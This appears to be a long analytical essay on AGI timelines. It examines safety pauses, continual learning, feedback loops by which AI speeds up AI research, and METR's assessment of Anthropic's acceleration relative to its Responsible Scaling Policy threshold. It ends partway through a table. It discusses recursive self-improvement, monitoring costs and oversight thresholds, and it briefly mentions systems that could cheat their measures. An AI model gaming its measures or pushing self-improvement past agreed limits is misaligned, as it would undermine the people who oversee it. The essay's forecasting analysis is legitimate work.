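Outsiders can't easily check how much effort fell. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing on October 26, about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that there was probably some delay, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

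In one respect, the pauses fit the theory that effort moves to the bottleneck. The companies had decided that they could not safely train their next models without better security and alignment, so those problems were holding up their progress. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and other projects. Extra money could not solve those problems within a few weeks, and effort on capabilities fell while the companies worked on them.

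The pauses will probably have little effect on when AGI arrives if they stay this short. Suppose a company stops all capability research for six weeks but keeps adding chips and staff, so that its effort still triples over the year. By the end of the year, it can do the missed work in two weeks, so a solution that was a year away arrives about two weeks late. The delay is the full six weeks if the later work can't start without the paused model. If other companies continue their research, the first AGI may not be delayed at all.

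Permanent safety requirements can delay progress more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference compute it monitors. If all research became 20% more expensive while effort tripled every year, progress would fall about two months behind, four times the length of the August pause. The actual delay should be shorter, because monitoring doesn't apply to all research.

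*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model for research on its successors, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out voluntarily. Over three generations of models, such a rule would add up to six to nine months of waiting, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older models in the meantime.

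## Whether AGI needs the hard problem solved: the case of continual learning

Whether solving a capability problem sooner would bring AGI closer depends on how that problem relates to the others that AGI requires solving, and on whether researchers can get the same result another way.

### Parallel, sequential and alternative routes

Suppose three problems will take 3, 4 and 6 years to solve. If AGI needs all three and researchers work on them in parallel, AGI arrives after 6 years. If researchers can start each problem only after finishing the one before, AGI arrives after 13 years. If solving any one of the three is enough, AGI arrives after 3 years, when the first is solved.

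| How the problems fit together | Years to AGI | If the 3-year problem takes 4 | If the 6-year problem takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel, all needed | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| In sequence, all needed | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Alternative routes, one needed | 3 | 4 | 3 |

With alternative routes, even the complete failure of the fastest one costs only a year, because the 4-year route is next.

Nobody knows which problem will be solved last. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it will be continual learning. If continual learning then takes an extra year to solve, AGI is delayed by a little under four months on average (30% of a year). The true figure is somewhat higher, because the extra year may make continual learning the last problem when it otherwise wouldn't have been.

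Alternative routes make the most difference when AGI requires many abilities. If it requires ten, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all ten are ready is only 11%. If researchers had two independent routes to each ability, with an 80% chance per route, the chance that all ten are ready would be 66%. A long list of missing abilities is therefore evidence for a late date only if there is just one way to get most of them.

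### Why continual learning might hold up AGI

Language models do not keep learning on the job as people do. A company trains a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and normally leaves them fixed once the model is in use. The model can still learn from its context, the text available to it during a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

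Patel described this limit in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. After spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his own production work, he rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraph, its next one could be good, but none of his preferences carried over to the next session. He compared using better written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play.

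He put even odds on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job as well as a human does by 2032. He thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also pointed to AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and he expected AGI, which he described as automating 95% of knowledge work, within a decade or two.

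The argument about spending is weaker than it looks. A company that expected to have a human-like learner in three years would still train its models to use spreadsheets now, because customers would pay for that skill in the meantime. Such training shows at most that the company doesn't expect to have one within months.

Another of Patel's examples is more persuasive. At a dinner, a biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But laboratories prepare their slides differently, and each laboratory has many small tasks like this, which a human employee learns without anyone building a training programme for each one.

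### Why imitation may not be enough

Language models first learn by imitation, since pretraining consists of predicting human text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation learning can never produce a continual learner.

A scientist who spends six months on a new subject may end up with ideas she didn't have before. To predict what she writes at the end from a record of how she began, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce six months of changes in her brain, using only the calculations it performs on its context. In effect, it would have to run a learning algorithm as good as hers without changing its weights. Byrnes thinks nothing a trained network can represent comes close to such an algorithm, however long the context.

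Someone could instead write a program that collects new data and keeps updating the weights. Byrnes replies that the learning would come from the program, not from imitation, and leaves open whether such a program would work. One critic in the discussion agreed that context alone is not enough, but was inclined to bet that slightly cleverer periodic retraining would be enough. Byrnes's argument is good evidence against expecting continual learning to emerge from more imitation, but it doesn't rule out the other routes.

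### How much experience a system needs

Updating a model's weights helps only if the job supplies enough experience to learn from, and some people think getting enough experience is the deeper problem. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from the same month, estimates the gap using AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post calculates that even if a professional player practised 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, a total of 23 years, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. It argues that adding data can't close a gap of that size for most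 skills because the data doesn't exist. For example, there are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions. The post puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

That confidence is hard to justify, because a language model starts a new task with knowledge from millions of books, whereas AlphaStar had no knowledge of the world outside its game. The post also relies on the claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, which the mathematical results of 2026 have made out of date.

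Poor efficiency also matters less when many copies of a system do the same job and pool what they learn. Suppose a person needs four months to learn a job and an AI system needs 2,500 times as much experience, or about 833 years. If 10,000 copies do the job at once, they collect that much in a month. Pooling doesn't work when the knowledge is specific to one workplace. For example, only Patel can teach a system what he likes in a video, and he can't give it that much feedback.

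Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on Patel's June essay, points out that AGI doesn't require a full solution. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expects AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A training run that size would make a system vastly superhuman almost at once if it learned as much per operation as the best humans. A system that learned much less efficiently could still reach human level, so human efficiency is the wrong standard for deciding when AGI arrives.

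### Workarounds

AI companies already have several partial substitutes for continual learning. The simplest is to give the model a longer context, so that it can use more of its experience. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei thinks the lack of human-style learning probably doesn't matter, and places learning from context somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

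Long contexts take a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). Baseten (2026), a company that sells services for running AI models, notes that this store soon takes up more memory than the model's weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from 2024, each token takes about 0.33 megabytes and the weights about 140 gigabytes, so the store would exceed the weights at roughly 430,000 tokens. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 2.5 million words in six months, which is more than 3 million tokens. Keeping all of that in context would take over a terabyte of memory for a single AI worker. Newer designs store less per token, but the model also has to find the relevant information in all that text.

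Memory files avoid most of that cost. The model writes notes at the end of a session and reads them at the start of the next. This works well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example. Even in programming, where nearly everything is text, Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

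Task-specific reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it can teach things that notes cannot. Its weakness is the cost of building a practice environment for each task. If an environment costs $20,000 and the task is worth $5,000 a year to one laboratory, nobody will build it. If AI systems could build it for $200, the same laboratory would recover the cost in about two weeks. This workaround gets better as AI systems become better engineers, even if they don't learn more efficiently. Greenblatt suspects that simple fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies just haven't turned it into an easy-to-use product.

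The last workaround is to retrain the model frequently on experience from its work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, until better methods replace it. A company that did this would have to keep the model from losing old abilities as it gains new ones.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives several reasons why AGI might come late, including that workarounds might fail. He worries that AI might lack memory in a way that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for". He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

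### Experiments on forgetting

A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) points out that the same network can usually do both tasks well if it trains on them together, so forgetting comes mainly from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. A company can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each round of retraining, though the rounds then cost more. The paper instead trains a network to find its own learning method, by rewarding good performance on both old and new tasks. It tests this on small image-recognition problems, which are very different from office work.

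In October 2025, researchers at Meta tried to limit forgetting in a language model. They gave the model a large bank of memory slots and, when teaching it new facts, changed only the slots it used most for those facts. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, and by 71% after LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. With the memory slots, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

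Earlier that year, a group at MIT had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage and wrote notes on it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on those notes and used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But as the model was fine-tuned on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

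These results are encouraging for frequent retraining, since the losses depend heavily on how the retraining is done. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could learn a job, because the models in both language-model experiments learned facts from text over a short period. An employee also learns judgement from sparse feedback over months.

### Why a solution might not bring AGI forward

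Solving continual learning could also leave the date of AGI unchanged. Vladimir Nesov argued this in a forum discussion, with 2026 to 2028 in mind. He said that pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative ability only in the narrow skills that people have chosen to train. Continual learning might only let a model adapt to a particular job at the shallow level. That would be worth a lot of money and might displace enough workers to alarm politicians, but nobody would yet know how to make the deep ability general.

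In the example at the start of this section, continual learning would then be the 4-year problem and general reinforcement learning the 6-year one. Nesov makes an exception for systems that can set up their own reinforcement learning whenever they need a new skill, which would make progress on both problems at once.

Another participant replied that continual learning should let AI systems carry out much longer tasks, which would make it a big step in its own right. The two positions are compatible if continual learning arrives gradually, as Patel expected in December 2025. An early version could be very useful even if AGI still required something else.

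### Patel's revision

Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought they could plausibly arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists him among many people who shortened their forecasts that month. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

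In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argues that models lack basic learning abilities. He says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) but can't be his video editor. However, he has changed his mind about who can do the remaining research. In December 2025, he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would discover the algorithm for AGI. He now expects AI systems that are good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

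The effect on the date can be large. Suppose that at the end of 2026 continual learning is eight years away at the ordinary pace of research. If AI systems take over AI research after two years and then do the remaining six years' work (roughly the time from GPT-3 to GPT-6) in one, the problem is solved at the end of 2029. But if AI systems can't take over AI research until they can learn on the job, it still takes until the end of 2034. Patel's old and new views therefore differ on whether AI research itself needs continual learning.

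An *AI 2027* co-author had made the same point in a comment on his June 2025 essay. The co-author gave continual learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, reasoning that once AI systems automated research, advances that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the same year.

Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In about two years, AI systems went from struggling with school competitions to producing, in 88 hours, the solution that OpenAI announced for a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that these systems have mostly proved things, and that there is little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI companies need these abilities less than mathematicians do, because the companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure both. He also cites the AI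 researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

He also relies on METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that sceptics complained about how much Anthropic had redacted, and pointed out that its spending on compute was growing even faster. Even if METR is right, faster improvement on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI systems can find a new way of learning.

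Cindy Wu, a critic, told Patel that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. His reply is convincing for pretraining, where the score is available immediately. Continual learning is harder to measure, because finding out whether a system has learned a job over six months takes six months. Even with unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could run only two such experiments a year in sequence. Patel's new forecast therefore depends on whether shorter tests, like the video game, reliably predict learning over months.

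### What would show that a workaround is enough

Patel's example of the video editor suggests a direct test. An employer could give an AI system and several new human employees the same job and the same feedback for six months, changing some of the requirements halfway through. The employer would test three versions of the AI system: one with no memory between sessions, one with notes and a long context, and one with regular retraining.

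The employer should compare how much each improves from month to month, because an AI system may start far ahead of a new employee and then not improve. If the version with notes or retraining improves as fast as the people and costs no more, including the cost of building any practice environments, the workaround is enough for that job. If it stops improving after a few weeks while the people continue to improve, Patel's original diagnosis was right. The employer would also have to bar the system from learning from other employers' data, since pooling would hide the weakness that matters most in unusual jobs, and repeat the early tasks at the end to check for forgetting.

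Existing benchmarks test only part of continual learning. A high score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, shows that a system can learn within a session, but it is little evidence of what the system would retain from months of work.

The result could differ from job to job. A system that kept up with human AI researchers but failed as a video editor would be enough for the route Patel now expects, because it could then work on continual learning. It would not yet be AGI by Alexander's definition, which requires a system to be able to do most knowledge-work jobs.

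## What limits AI systems in speeding up AI research

Patel's new forecast depends on AI systems doing much of the remaining research themselves. They already help a good deal. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. AI progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research enough to make the next one larger.

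### Once round the loop

Suppose a company trains a better AI model. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so they get more research done. That research produces better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same training compute. The company then uses those algorithms to train a still better model, and the process repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of each step with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

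(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the ratio r from the Jones equation, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1 for AI. At that value, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient than they would have been.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, since either change lets a company train as if it had twice as many chips. In the formula's units, this effect is 6.5.

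The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest to measure. It is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when a company's AI model gains one point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence about it, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Each extra point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. That point then leads to algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which add another point.

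Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

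The true figure could be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overstated their gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood's formula implies that even a real fourfold speed-up of labour would make research only 2.15 times as fast, which is about 5% per point.

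However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest gains could therefore be above the threshold while the average is still below it.

### Speed-up, acceleration and explosion

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, a one-point gain leads to another 0.6 points, then to 0.3 more, and so on until the total is about 2.4 points. If growth in chips and staff keeps producing such gains at a steady rate, the loop eventually makes progress 2.4 times as fast, and the pace then levels off. If k is the number of points that each one-point gain leads to in the next round, the pace eventually rises by a factor of

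1 / (1 − k).

The table applies this formula, on the assumption that the elasticities stay constant.

| Extra research effort per point | k | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 4.5 times |
| above 15% | above 1 | keeps rising |

The first three rows are useful speed-ups, but progress would slow down if people stopped adding chips and staff. Acceleration sustains itself only if k is above 1. At 20% per point, a one-point gain leads to 1.3 points, then 1.7, then 2.2, and progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and researchers.

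In an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixty months. In the simplest models, this happens in any loop with a constant k above 1.

Changing elasticities probably limit how far real feedback loops can speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part holds it back. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes. If AI makes one process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 units. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency could at most double until AI improved the other process too. Some improvements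 also have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Money can strengthen the loop. Better AI models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops make the threshold easier to reach, but they leave them out of their calibration, partly because the loops work more slowly.

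### Research judgement

If AI systems can do some parts of research but not others, the people who do the rest become the bottleneck. Many researchers suspect that people will still be needed for judgement, or "taste", the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research in July 2026, using research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that being able to run experiments is not enough to do open-ended research well.

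Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. They also cite one study in which experts rated AI research ideas favourably compared with people's, and another that found AI systems weak in both taste and execution. An AI system may be good at choosing the next step in a project but poor at judging whether the whole project was worth doing.

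If 10% of research work is judgement that people have to supply, and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. Progress could therefore become much faster, but it could not keep accelerating indefinitely while people still had to supply the judgement.

Running more copies of an AI system may not let it solve harder research problems. Cunningham and a co-author compare AI research to picking apples when the AI can reach only to a certain height. More copies pick the apples within reach sooner, but only a better model can reach the higher ones. Autonomous AI research may therefore produce a burst of improvements and then slow down until the next model is ready.

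### Compute and data

The evidence on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI research is inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates point in opposite directions. Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research also need compute to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share rose from 0.1% to 10%, about a tenth of the compute previously available for experiments and training would now be running AI workers.

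Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose both start at 10, so that capability is 100. If AI researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays the same, capability is still 100. If T also rises to 20, capability becomes 400.

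Algorithmic progress has been faster in large models than in small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size. So we can't tell from the past record how much progress AI researchers could make without more chips.

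Data could also limit how much AI systems speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of pretraining text. Filtering seems to give a one-time gain, because the worst text can be removed only once. The data used to train models further after pretraining may be easier to expand. AI systems could help design practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which case a better model would also produce better data for the next one.

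### The time each round takes

A new model cannot help with research until a company has trained it, tested it and given it to its researchers. Toby Ord drew attention to the length of this cycle in August 2026. If part of each cycle takes a fixed amount of time, AI can shorten only the rest.

Suppose a company develops each new model in a round of three months of research followed by three months of training and testing, and each model halves the research time for the next. The first round takes six months, the second 4.5 and the third 3.75, but no round can take less than the three months needed for training and testing. The company therefore goes from two rounds a year to almost four. Progress could still accelerate if each round brought a larger improvement than the last, but infinitely many rounds can't fit into a finite time when each has a minimum length.

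The time needed to train a model may not stay fixed. More efficient algorithms let a company reach the same capability with a shorter training run, and it can train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or one every month or two. The training runs may have overlapped, however, so each model did not necessarily have time to help much with the next.

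### Better AI workers and more of them

AI systems can contribute more to research by learning to do tasks that only people could do before, or by doing their existing tasks with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls the first capability and the second efficiency, and shows that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both when compute and staff are fixed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for AI systems to do the work of another 1,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, research capacity can only double, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. If AI can do only half of the tasks but becomes so efficient that AI labour is unlimited, people still have to do the other half. Capacity can then rise about sixfold at most, under the paper's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. If AI can do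 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

The paper calculates a return for each kind of improvement:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β).

As before, λ measures the loss from duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1%, each unit of compute does η% more research work and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which the paper assumes is below 1. Progress eventually sustains its own acceleration if both returns are above 1, and eventually slows if either is below 1.

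The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In 49% of the paper's many random draws of the uncertain inputs, both returns were above 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, which makes it the more likely limit.

Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI models are becoming more efficient, since published estimates of this rate differ about tenfold. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could therefore resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing better data on efficiency.

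The finding that capability is probably not the limit is less certain than it looks. The capability estimate extrapolates METR's time horizons, which are measured on software and research tasks. If research judgement improves more slowly than performance on those tasks, capability could be the limit. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the 49% figure may be too high.

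Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. An efficiency return just above 1 is consistent with that estimate, because the newer model is about whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on compute and staffing. They also interviewed about fifteen employees.

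METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz quotes the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considers other evidence, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

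METR's result depends on which models it includes and how it analyses their scores. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

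METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement on other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration from the loop to come first in such tasks, and it might not spread to the rest of the economy.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, which sceptics had suspected, did not cause the speed-up that began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR does not think these can account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it considers that number very uncertain.

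Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

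Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a sensible reason to keep the details secret, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement for the most important number. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

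### How METR's finding fits Anthropic's own

Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a doubling was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. According to Mowshowitz, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

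These figures are compatible with METR's, since an estimate just below 2 is well inside METR's range and METR had data from models that finished training later. But METR criticised how Anthropic presented its estimate. The public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

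The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

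### How strong the loop is now

A doubled pace does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff throughout, and in the simple model above, a loop with a k of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace and then stops accelerating it.

We can use METR's figures to estimate k roughly. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A k of about 0.4 would eventually produce that speedup. The real value may well be higher, because a stronger loop takes time to have its full effect and AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. Both inputs are so uncertain that this calculation can't rule out a k above 1.

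Cotra uses reasoning similar to Redwood's to estimate how much faster researchers themselves would have to work. For overall progress to go twice as fast, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour would have to be four to nine times as fast. Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, which Redwood's figure of 5.3 leaves out.

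In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The implications for the loop depend on how much better the new model was. If it was ten points better on the index, reported productivity rose by about 7% per point, well below the 15% threshold. If it was only four points better, the increase was 19% per point. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

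The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right and "strength" means k, then k is now 0.1 to 0.2, and AI would eventually speed up progress by a factor of at most 1.25. That is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimates, though not with the lower end of its range.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relies mainly on internal data from OpenAI and Google. It finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Naam argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. This is a good reason to doubt that doubling the pace of well-specified tasks doubles the pace of everything. The evidence applies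 less to Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. AI's usefulness to people could also grow rapidly even if the tasks it can complete alone grow slowly.

Anthropic employees told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

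METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. A clearer test is whether the pace of progress keeps rising while chips and staff grow at their usual rate. If the pace levels off at about twice the old one, then AI is very useful for AI research but doesn't speed it up enough to sustain the acceleration.

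## Whether an obstacle to self-improvement leaves more time before AGI

If a lack of research judgement or compute stopped AI from speeding up AI research much further, AGI would not necessarily be further off than people had thought, though many would conclude that it was. That depends on what they had expected before and on whether AGI faces the same obstacle.

### Four years of work at two speeds

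Suppose AGI is four years away at the baseline pace, which is the speed of progress without further acceleration from recursive self-improvement (RSI). Once strong RSI begins, progress runs at k times the baseline pace. (In the previous section, k was the strength of the feedback loop.) An obstacle delays strong RSI for τ years and then disappears.

During those τ years, ordinary research continues and completes τ of the four years' work. The remaining 4 − τ years' work then takes 1/k as long as it otherwise would. If τ is no more than 4, AGI therefore arrives after

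T = τ + (4 − τ)/k

years. T is the window, and the second term is the final interval, the time from the start of strong RSI until AGI. The table shows both for k = 4.

| Years until the obstacle disappears (τ) | Window | Final interval |
|---|---|---|
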